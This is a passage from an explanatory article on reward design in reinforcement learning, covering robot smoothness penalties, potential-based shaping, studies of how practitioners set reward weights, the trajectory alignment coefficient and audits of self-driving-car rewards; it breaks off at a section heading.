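An attempt counted as a success if the robot's height stayed within 20 centimetres of the recording, its heading within 0.5 radians and every tracked body part within 50 centimetres. When the researchers removed the effort and smoothness penalties together, failures on the hard movements fell from 8.2% to 4.7%, but the action rate rose to 2.7 times its former value and the action jerk to four times. The larger movements that the recordings called for do not fully explain these increases, because the share of variation in the robot's commands at high frequencies,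 between 8 and 25 cycles per second, also rose from 0.9% to 6.3%. This share increased in 4,309 of 4,319 recordings. The comparison does not show which of the two penalties had been limiting the robot's performance.

A penalty in the reward lowers the return of any movement that requires quick changes, so the algorithm may avoid the movement altogether. A penalty in the loss leaves the score of the movement alone and acts on the network's output. In the Grad-CAPS version, the loss is

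ordinary training loss + λ × average of ½‖μₜ₊₁ − 2μₜ + μₜ₋₁‖²

where μₜ is the network's command at step t, before the algorithm adds random variation to explore. This is the same second difference that Shen and colleagues put in the reward of their grid planner. It is zero for a steady change, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, and large for a jittery one, such as 0, 1, 0, 1. CAPS penalises the change from each command to the next, so it treats those two sequences alike.

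*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) explains that the second part of CAPS slightly perturbs the robot's state and penalises the network if the command changes much. According to *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026), early methods of this kind restricted the network everywhere, which took away some of the flexibility it needed, so later ones apply the restriction locally.

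Grad-CAPS made the robot move almost as smoothly as the reward penalties had, but kept less than half of the improvement on hard movements. The designer also still has to choose λ, which sets how much smoothness counts against success. That trade-off is now in the loss instead of the reward, so someone checking the reward would not find it.

The finished controller, made by combining several trained policies and training the result further, succeeded on 94.89% of the hard movements. Its action rate was 1.03, nearly twice that of the standard controller. Jiang and colleagues consider 1.46 too rough for a real robot, but they have not yet published systematic tests on one, so the acceptable limit is unclear. Some movements also retained a slow, visible sway, which a larger λ did not remove. Neither formula penalises the sway much because it changes the commands very little from step to step.

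### What the penalties stand for

In *Robust Robot Walker*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) say that their regularisation terms, as such penalties are usually called, are meant to make a robot move "smoothly, safely, and naturally". These are different aims, and *No More Marching* (2025) separates them, with one group of terms for energy efficiency, smoothness and compatibility with the hardware, and another for a natural gait.

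Researchers often use joint acceleration as a proxy for the shocks that wear out gears, but some measure the shocks more directly. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) penalises the foot's speed at touchdown to reduce gear wear and noise. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) penalises landing forces above 1,100 newtons and foot speeds above 1.5 metres per second close to the ground. These measures are still predictions of wear, and checking them would mean running robots until their parts failed.

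Squared torque is a stand-in for energy use. The heat lost in a motor's windings rises with the square of the torque, but squared torque leaves out the energy the motor uses to move the leg. Bjelonic and colleagues instead calculate the heat from the motor's resistance, its gear ratio and the torque it produces per unit of current, then add the mechanical power, which is the joint's torque times its speed.

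Action rate has more to do with getting a controller to work outside the simulator. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses only three penalties, for joint limits, action rate and self-collision, and calls them critical for transfer to a real robot. *GeCCo* (2025) likewise describes smoothing terms as important for transfer. A low action rate in simulation shows only that the commands are steady. Only a test on the real robot can show whether it walks, because that also depends on how well the simulator represents friction, delays and the motors.

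Smoothness is also weak evidence of a natural gait, because a robot can shuffle smoothly on bent legs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior* that methods that ignore whether a gait looks human typically produce bent legs and mechanical movement. Still, an indirect measure sometimes works. Bjelonic and colleagues trained the four-legged ANYmal with their energy term in an accurate simulator, and it began walking with straighter knees even though the reward had no term for knee posture.

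### Shorter rewards

Many reward terms compensate for faults elsewhere, such as an inaccurate simulator. Bjelonic and colleagues describe engineers who see a problem on the real robot, adjust the reward and train again, often many times, when the underlying fault is in the simulator. They fitted their simulator to about 20 seconds of data recorded while the robot swung its legs in the air. After that, four terms were enough: following the commanded speed, energy, collisions and foot speed at touchdown. Three of the weights were the same for their three main robots. The energy weight was eight times larger for a 4-kilogram robot than for two that weigh over 50 kilograms, which makes sense because a small robot uses much less power.

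Cost of transport is the energy a robot uses divided by the product of its weight and the distance it travels. On a 400-metre running track, it was 1.27 for the newer ANYmal D and 1.86 for the older ANYmal C, which used a controller from earlier work. That is a 32% reduction, but the robot and the simulator model had changed as well as the reward, so the saving from the new energy term cannot be determined from this comparison.

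*OmniRetarget* (2025) makes a similar argument about robots that copy human movement. When the reference motions contain errors, such as feet in the wrong place, designers compensate by adding reward terms for foot contact and flight time. Five terms were enough when the references were clean.

Seo and colleagues reduced the reward for humanoid walking to fewer than ten terms:

- following the commanded speed and turning rate
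- lifting the feet to a set height
- staying near a default posture
- keeping the feet parallel and uncrossed
- staying up
- keeping the torso upright
- changing commands gradually

Nearly the same terms worked on two different humanoids, and training took 15 minutes on a single graphics card. But the experiments compare learning algorithms, so they don't show how a reward with more terms would have performed under the same conditions. The designers also built some of their preferences into the training procedure instead of the reward. An attempt ends when anything other than a foot touches the ground, and mirrored data encourages a symmetrical gait.

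Another option is to turn penalties into constraints, so that the designer sets limits instead of weights. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adjusts the penalty weights automatically during training to keep the robot within its limits. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reworks an earlier reward for human-like walking in this way. The original reward was speed minus effort minus "pain", which covers strain at the joint limits and impact with the ground. Its designers searched extensively for the four weights that best matched human gait. Bjelonic and colleagues object that constraints only shift part of the tuning to the limits, which someone still has to choose and scale.

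### Copying recorded movement

Designers can also use recordings of people to define what is natural. The arm-movement researchers tried to work out which quantity people minimise when they move, but a robot can imitate the resulting movement without anyone knowing that quantity.

A common method is the adversarial motion prior. A second network, called the discriminator, looks at pairs of successive poses and learns to output 1 for recorded movement and −1 for the robot's. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) gives the resulting style reward as

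max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²)

where D is the discriminator's output. The robot earns 1 if D is 1, 0.75 if D is 0 and nothing if D is −1. The discriminator keeps training alongside the robot, so the robot has to become harder and harder to distinguish from the recordings. In this case the recordings were 127 clips of people walking, and the total reward was 0.9 times the task reward plus 0.1 times the style reward.

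In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) learned a style reward from a few seconds of motion capture of a German shepherd. A real four-legged robot trained with this reward moved efficiently and changed gait naturally, without the usual complex reward.

Later work suggests the substitution is only partial. *T-GMP* (2026) reports that a style reward makes training much less sensitive to the weights, so one set can be used for many training runs, but it keeps terms for smoothness and energy. *ADP* (2026) points out that these methods mostly match positions and speeds, not forces. A robot has motors instead of muscles, and its weight is distributed differently from a person's, so it could reproduce a person's poses while putting too much strain on its joints.

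A style reward can also restrict a robot's movement. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it helped the robot learn walking-type gaits faster and follow them more accurately, but it reduced the range of movement in running and jumping. The researchers therefore left it out for those two, much as Jiang and colleagues had removed their smoothness penalties for fast movements.

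Zhang and colleagues note that training the discriminator alongside the robot is unstable, and that its single score doesn't show which part of a movement is wrong. They trained a network in advance to generate human-like movement, froze it, and rewarded the robot for matching the joint angles and body positions the network predicted. They report more natural movement than existing methods produce, in simulation and on a real robot. *FMP* (2026) also uses a network trained in advance, which avoids retraining a discriminator for every new policy. Its designers can inspect the movement the robot is supposed to follow and limit the comparison to particular parts of the body.

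In all these methods, the choice of recordings determines some of the behaviour that the weights used to determine. Li and colleagues left out recordings of crawling and jumping because they wanted a robot that handles objects. Recordings of people walking show how to coordinate arms and legs, but not how hard an 80-kilogram machine may put its feet down in a flat with neighbours below, or how close it may pass to someone sitting in a chair.

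## Setting the weights by hand: two experiments with practitioners

Most designers arrive at weights like these by trial and error. They propose a reward, train an agent on it, watch its behaviour, adjust the reward and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experts in reinforcement learning about the last reward they had designed, and 92% had worked this way. An earlier survey of driving rewards found the same. Booth and colleagues then tested how this process affects rewards, using a task whose true objective they knew so they could tell when a reward was wrong.

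### Four numbers for a hungry agent

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid, four or six squares on a side, with food in one corner and water in another. In each of 200 steps, the agent moves one square, eats, or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true objective is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

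The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so a designer has four numbers to choose, one for each combination. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise reproduces the true objective exactly. That reward is [0, 0, 1, 1] for the combinations hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither, in that order.

Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and removed combinations that would obviously keep the agent at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each function with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the future reward for every action in every state. They ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger during training, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again.

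They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings put each pair of items in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing it to 0.5 gave 0.04. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the estimates, gave 0.11. A reward's rank under one setting was therefore almost no help in predicting its rank under another. In 400,000 steps of training, for example, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] produced about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

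Some of this is expected, because the discount factor affects both which behaviour is best and how the agent learns. In the larger grid, food and water can be 16 steps apart. A reward at that distance keeps 85% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, 3% at 0.8 and almost nothing at 0.5.

Switching algorithms had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on 107 rewards written by practitioners, and the correlations between the rankings ran from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 30 new runs of each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, but the change shows how noisy an average of ten runs can be. Such noise also pushes rank correlations towards zero, so the true correlations may be somewhat higher than the published ones.

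Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it performs better than an alternative under the conditions its designer tested but worse over a wider range of algorithms, settings and tasks. Overfitting also makes research results harder to interpret. If a team tunes its reward to its own algorithm, a rival algorithm can look worse on the same task simply because nobody tuned the reward for it.

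### Thirty practitioners

In the second part of the study, 30 people from four American research universities, most of them doctoral students, chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. They each had an hour and talked aloud as they worked. The designers of the ten best agents would receive an extra $10.

The researchers first checked whether each submitted reward described the task correctly. They computed each reward's best policy directly, so that poor learning could not affect the result, and compared that policy's time without hunger to the best achievable time. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 did. The other 16 (53%) described a different task from the one their designers had in mind, so better training would not have helped.

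All the available algorithms could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97% of participants submitted a more elaborate reward. The table shows four of the rewards they tried.

| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True objective | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P20, early attempt | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| P20, submitted | −5 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| P23, submitted | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
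| P25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |

To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. They trained new agents on every reward these people had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. In 15 of the 22 cases, an earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one on at least one algorithm. For instance, with DDQN, P20's early attempt scored 138,092 and the submitted reward only 1,031. The size of the rewards may be partly responsible, because large rewards can disrupt learning when an algorithm's settings suit smaller ones.

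The threshold for "clearly beat" was 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or an average of four steps in an episode of 200. A loss on any one of the three algorithms was enough, so some of the 15 may have made a good choice for the algorithm they were using.

### Scoring moments instead of adding them up

Most of the invalid rewards had a common cause. Of the 30 participants, 83% chose their numbers by asking how good it is to be in each state. P25 gave the best state 1 and the worst −1, and placed the other two in between, judging thirst to be worse than hunger. This is a sensible way to rank single moments, but a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over many steps.

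Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller grid. Under P25's reward, the agent earns 0.3 per step on the way to the food, then 1 per step for about ten steps of eating, until thirst returns. On the nine steps back, it is hungry and thirsty and loses 1 per step. The whole trip earns 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 in 28 steps. If the agent keeps drinking instead, it earns 0.3 per step, or 8.4 in the same time. The best plan under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat, which scores zero on the true objective.

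This calculation is slightly simplified. Thirst can also begin on the way to the food, which makes the trip less attractive, and brief spells of thirst at the water could reduce the 8.4 to about 5, but drinking still scores higher. If the food is only three steps away, however, the same calculation gives 7.9 for eating and 4.8 for drinking over 16 steps. A designer who tried the reward on an easy layout could have seen it work and stopped testing.

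Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating. One of them, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food. But P23's own submission gives a reward of 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

The true objective was known and four numbers could express it perfectly, so the designers only had to choose the weights. A wrong weight is easy to correct once someone has found it, but half of these designers did not find theirs, even on a grid of 16 or 36 squares. Such mistakes might be harder to spot in larger tasks, but Booth and colleagues studied only this one. Experienced engineers with more than an hour might do better.

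### Reward shaping and the circling bicycle

P25's reward of 0.3 for quenched thirst is an example of reward shaping, since drinking matters only as a step towards eating. Designers add such rewards because an agent rewarded only for success has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds.

In their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Booth and colleagues quote this advice and point out that the textbook itself departs from it when it adds a bonus for exploration. Knox illustrates the difference in his lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, with an agent that should reach a goal square as fast as possible. A reward of −1 per step until it arrives works, because the return is then the negative of the travel time. A reward of 1 for each step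 towards the goal and 0 for any other step fails, though it looks just as reasonable, because the agent can keep collecting reward by stepping back and forth forever.

The same loophole explains why the bicycle rode in circles in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). The circles had a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and on each lap the bicycle received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it.

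Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle's problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. Moving forward and back therefore gives (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this often enough can collect more than the 100 it would get for reaching the goal.

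### Why a potential makes shaping safe

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of shaping that avoids such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back.

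To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term, much as the sections of a telescope slide into one another. After n steps, all that remains is

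γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on forever, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the first term disappears, provided the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the designer can set the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

Without discounting, the extra reward for a loop that ends where it began is Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0. Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. Moving forward and back now earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, which is the penalty for two moves. Every route from the first position to the goal earns exactly 9 extra, regardless of its length.

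P25 could have encouraged drinking in the same way, by giving a potential of 0.3 to every state in which the agent isn't thirsty and 0 to every other state. If we ignore discounting, the agent would gain 0.3 when it quenched its thirst and lose 0.3 when thirst returned, so it would earn nothing extra by standing at the water.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some task. Other kinds of shaping may be harmless in practice, but their designers have no general guarantee. The progress term in Shen and colleagues' grid planner, which rewards reductions in distance, has the safe form only without discounting. At their discount factor of 0.99, it equals safe shaping plus a small penalty at each step, which is 1% of the remaining distance times the term's weight. This penalty is harmless enough for a robot that should reach its goal quickly.

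A good potential is an estimate of the return the agent can still expect from each state. In one grid experiment that Klassen describes, a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The researchers set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the expected number of steps left.

The guarantee has conditions that Knox says people often overlook. One is that the agent stores a separate value for each state, whereas most modern systems use a neural network that only approximates these values. The proof also assumes that the task ends on its own or runs forever. If the designer cuts off episodes after 200 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, 13% of the last state's potential remains in the total, and the agent can gain from being in a promising state when time runs out.

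Safe shaping also preserves the original reward's definition of the task, including any mistakes in it. Knox therefore recommends keeping one function that defines the task and a separate one that helps the agent learn, as do Booth and colleagues. The designer can then plot both returns during training and see whether the agent is improving at the task or only at collecting shaping rewards. Many of the robot rewards described earlier mix the two functions. Jeon, Heim and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that naively written shaping terms can conflict with the desired behaviour and cause erratic performance when poorly tuned.

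### Measuring agreement with a person

Designers who work by trial and error usually judge a reward by training an agent on it, which is slow and mixes the quality of the reward with that of the algorithm. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a check that needs no training. A person who knows the task compares pairs of trajectories, and the designer calculates which trajectory in each pair has the higher return. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the two sets of answers agree. It is Kendall's tau again, in a version that allows for ties:

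(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's judgements and the reward's scores, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's scores, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgements. With 15 pairs, of which 12 agree, 3 disagree and none are tied, the coefficient is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. If those last three pairs were tied in the reward's scores instead, the coefficient would be 12/√(15 × 12), or about 0.89.

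Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the coefficient. In a task that runs forever, potential-based shaping does not change it either, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state. The shaping terms telescope, so they add the same constant to both returns and preserve their order.

The coefficient counts every pair equally, however serious the disagreement. In an example from the 2025 paper, a reward matches a person's likely judgement on five of six comparisons, for a score of 0.67. In the other comparison, the reward favours a drive with a 10% chance of a crash over leaving the car parked.

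Muslimani and colleagues first tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. Other researchers now use the coefficient to score learned rewards. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) compare each learned reward's ranking of 500 trajectories with that of a known reward instead of a person's.

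### Eight weights for a lunar lander

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave practitioners the harder job of setting weights from scratch. In the simulation Lunar Lander, a craft has to land between two flags. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight features:

- change in distance to the pad
- change in speed
- change in tilt
- change in the number of legs on the ground
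- use of the side engines
- use of the main engine
- crashing
- landing safely

One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, studied 15 of these pairs and tried to find weights that matched the researcher's preferences. After every change, they saw the return of both trajectories in each pair. Six of them also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient. The other five had the same information, but would have had to count the agreements themselves.

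Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each person's final reward and ran 125 test landings. A landing counted as a success if at least one leg touched down on the pad.

| Group | Success rate for each participant's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With the coefficient | 0, 0.17, 0.60, 0.99, 1, 1 | 0.63 |
| Without it | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.99 | 0.20 |

The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided test), but it depends on very few people. One more success in the group without the coefficient would have doubled that group's average to 0.40. Those who saw the coefficient also rated the work about 30% less demanding, though they still averaged 44 rounds of adjustment, compared with 50 for the others.

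The individual weights show how people went wrong. Two participants, one from each group, gave distance a positive weight, which rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad. Another, who did not see the coefficient, gave crashing a weight of +20. All three rewards had a success rate of zero. One person who did see the coefficient set seven weights to zero and rewarded a safe landing with 1,000. That reward had a coefficient of 0.73 but a success rate of only 0.17. Nothing in it depended on where the craft came down, and it gave the agent no guidance before the first safe landing. Either problem could explain the low success rate.

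A high coefficient did not guarantee good landings in other cases either. One reward with a coefficient of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, while another with 0.62 always did. The coefficient measures how well the reward agrees with a person's judgements of existing trajectories, but training can lead an agent to behave in ways that none of those trajectories show.

### From tuning to learning

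Since the practitioners were adjusting weights to raise a number, Muslimani and colleagues had a computer do it. Ordinary optimisation cannot work on the coefficient directly, because it stays constant until a pair changes sides and then jumps. Their smooth substitute, Soft-TAC, is the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. As α grows, each pair contributes almost exactly 1 for agreement or −1 for disagreement, and if there are no ties, the average approaches the coefficient. The experiments used α = 1.

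The usual method of learning from comparisons minimises the cross-entropy loss, which responds much more strongly than Soft-TAC to large disagreements. If the reward scores the trajectory the person rejected 3 points higher than the one they chose, cross-entropy adjusts the weights at 95% of its maximum strength and Soft-TAC at about 1%. Ignoring the pair is an advantage if the person clicked the wrong button. On the 148 Lunar Lander comparisons, Soft-TAC reached a success rate of 0.70 and cross-entropy 0.50, but the difference was not significant. The simulation's standard reward reached 1.00.

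The larger test used Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. For fast driving, the researchers fitted only the weight on progress along the track, using 1,429 comparisons that a program had made by lap time. Fitting with Soft-TAC raised the weight from its standard value of 1 to 7, while fitting with cross-entropy lowered it to 0.5. The average best lap over 552 cars was 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 276.0 with the standard reward and 277.7 with cross-entropy.

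For driving style, human judges ranked videos of 79 races from aggressive to timid, which gave 118 comparisons. This time the researchers fitted two weights, the reward for overtaking and the penalty for collisions, which are both 0.5 in the standard reward. For aggressive driving, Soft-TAC set the overtaking reward to 2.7 and the collision penalty to almost zero. For timid driving, it set them to zero and 2.4. The aggressive cars collided and left the track far more often than the timid ones, but they also overtook more and finished in better positions. However, they did not overtake significantly more often or finish higher than cars trained on the standard reward, because they lost time spinning and leaving the track.

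These results show that comparisons can set one or two weights in a reward when engineers have already worked out the other parts. In a footnote on the Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues say they assume the listed features are sufficient to represent the objective. To prove that Soft-TAC finds the right reward, they similarly assume that some choice of weights satisfies all of the person's preferences.

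The coefficient can reveal a missing feature, because some pairs will stay wrong whatever the weights. Soft-TAC, however, largely ignores such pairs. Muslimani and colleagues present this as a strength, and they mention context that the features do not capture as one reason a pair might be impossible to fit. For example, someone might prefer path B in the living room to path C, which is shorter and equally smooth but passes too close to the chair. Cross-entropy would keep lowering the weight on length, as if the person liked long routes, while Soft-TAC would soon ignore the comparison. To discover that the chair matters, a designer would have to look for what the pairs still wrong after training have in common, and that works only if the clips include a robot passing close to someone.

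## Nineteen published driving rewards put to the test

A single comparison of two trajectories can expose a serious fault in a reward without any training, provided everyone agrees which trajectory is better. Knox and colleagues used such comparisons in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, first posted in 2021. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find from the leading conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning. They studied ten of these closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for details the papers omitted.

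The audit has eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows a problem in the reward, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | The worse of two drives scores higher | 7 of 9 |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
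| Loopholes | Trained agents keep doing something unwanted that the reward pays for | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | No term measures an outcome that matters | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward to improve the agent's results | All 8 whose designers described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

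The shaped rewards gave credit for habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, steering straight or overtaking. Each habit is wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The one loophole was in a racing game, where the reward favoured the centre of the track and its designers noticed that the cars stayed there even when a better line was available.

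### Crash or park

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two cases. In one, the car drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. They presumed that everyone affected would prefer the parked car.

They could estimate both scores for only nine of the ten rewards, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's simulation. Where a paper did not give the length of the trip, they usually assumed one kilometre. The scores below can be compared within a row but not between rows.

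| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town streets, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway, 2019 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town streets, 2020 (first reward) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town streets, 2020 (second reward) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Left turn at a junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
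| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The crash score in the last row follows from that paper's reward formula. The audit's appendix gives −516, which is inconsistent with the result calculated later in the appendix.

In the first seven rows, the crash scores higher than parking. The car gains reward at every step but receives the crash penalty only once, and that penalty is often tiny. The 2017 reward adds 1 per metre and deducts 0.00002 for total damage to the car, which is as much as the car gains by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The 2018 reward for town streets deducts 100 for hitting a car or a pedestrian. At 60 kilometres per hour it also adds 60 every tenth of a second, so the car makes up the penalty in less than two tenths of a second.

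Knox and colleagues make an exception for the racing game, which they say shouldn't be held to the safety standards of real roads. Without it, the count is six out of eight.

### How much risk a reward accepts

All nine rewards score arrival highest, so a car that was certain to arrive would gain nothing by crashing. When arrival is uncertain, however, a reward can favour a risky drive over parking. In the driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, arriving scores 10, parking 0 and crashing −50. A drive with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the score for parking.

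The third check therefore asks how likely success must be before driving is worth it. The indifference point is the probability p at which driving and parking have the same expected score:

score for parking = p × score for arriving + (1 − p) × score for crashing

Knox and colleagues convert p into kilometres per collision:

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

Here p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and 0.5 is the half trip that ends in the crash.

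Suppose a reward adds 0.1 per metre on a one-kilometre trip and deducts 100 for a crash. Arriving scores 100, crashing halfway scores 50 − 100 = −50, and parking scores 0. If a car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, its average score is 100p − 50(1 − p), which is zero when p = 1/3. At that rate, three drives average two crashes over two kilometres, or one per kilometre. A car that crashes less often than this outscores a parked one on average. If the designer lowers the crash penalty to 40, even crashing halfway scores 10, which is more than parking.

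In this example, the car receives a reward of 100 per kilometre, so it breaks even when the reward it receives between crashes equals the penalty. For penalties above 50, the distance per crash is therefore the penalty divided by 100. A designer who wanted at least 2,000 kilometres between crashes would need a penalty of 200,000.

The two published rewards that passed the second check did badly on the third. Under the left-turn reward, one crash every 0.11 kilometres is acceptable, and under the crowd reward, one every 1.02 kilometres. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that. Even under the strictest, the crowd reward, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often would be acceptable.

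The comparison is rough because the human figures include only crashes reported to the police, and the crowd simulation involves 40-metre trips at about walking pace, with many more chances per kilometre to hit someone than on an ordinary road. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

The results also depend on how long a parked car has to wait. Under the left-turn reward, a parked car loses only 1 point because the simulation stops after 20 seconds. The reward deducts 0.01 points every fifth of a second, so a car blocked for three and a half minutes would lose more by waiting than the 10.1 points it loses in the crash.

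Knox and colleagues calculated these scores without discounting, which they consider correct for a task that ends, but nearly all the papers discounted rewards during training. Discounting can make the problem worse. In the worked example, a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, with ten time steps per second, takes 300 steps to reach its crash at the halfway point. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty of 100 counts for 5 when the car sets off, while the 50 the car earns on the way counts for 16. Setting off towards a certain crash therefore scores 11, which is more than parking scores. The penalty is discounted less as the crash gets closer, so the car may still learn to brake.

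### The case for light penalties

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. A car that has just started learning crashes constantly, so if the penalty is heavy, standing still may score higher than its current driving, and the car may learn to stay still. It then gathers no more driving experience and never improves. With the worked example's penalty of 200,000, a beginner that crashed once per kilometre would gain 100 and lose 200,000 for every kilometre it drove.

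Knox and colleagues reply that whether a penalty stops the car depends on how well the car drives. A penalty that suits a beginner would have to rise as the car improved, but the definition of the task should not change with the car's skill. They suggest starting training with a policy that already drives reasonably well. Alternatively, the designer can set the true penalty according to the risk people would accept, begin training with a lower one, and gradually raise it to the true value. The lower penalty is then a temporary form of shaping that no longer affects which policy is best once it ends.

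This answers the objection in principle, and some walking robots already train with penalties that start weak and grow. However, Knox and colleagues did not test it on cars. They leave it to future work to show that a car can learn from a reward that passes their first three checks. A very large penalty may also fail because some algorithms clip extreme rewards. In Knox's example, a collision scores −1,000,000 and arriving scores 1. If the algorithm limits every reward to between −1 and 1, the penalty for a collision becomes only as large as the reward for arriving.

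### What the rewards omit or count twice

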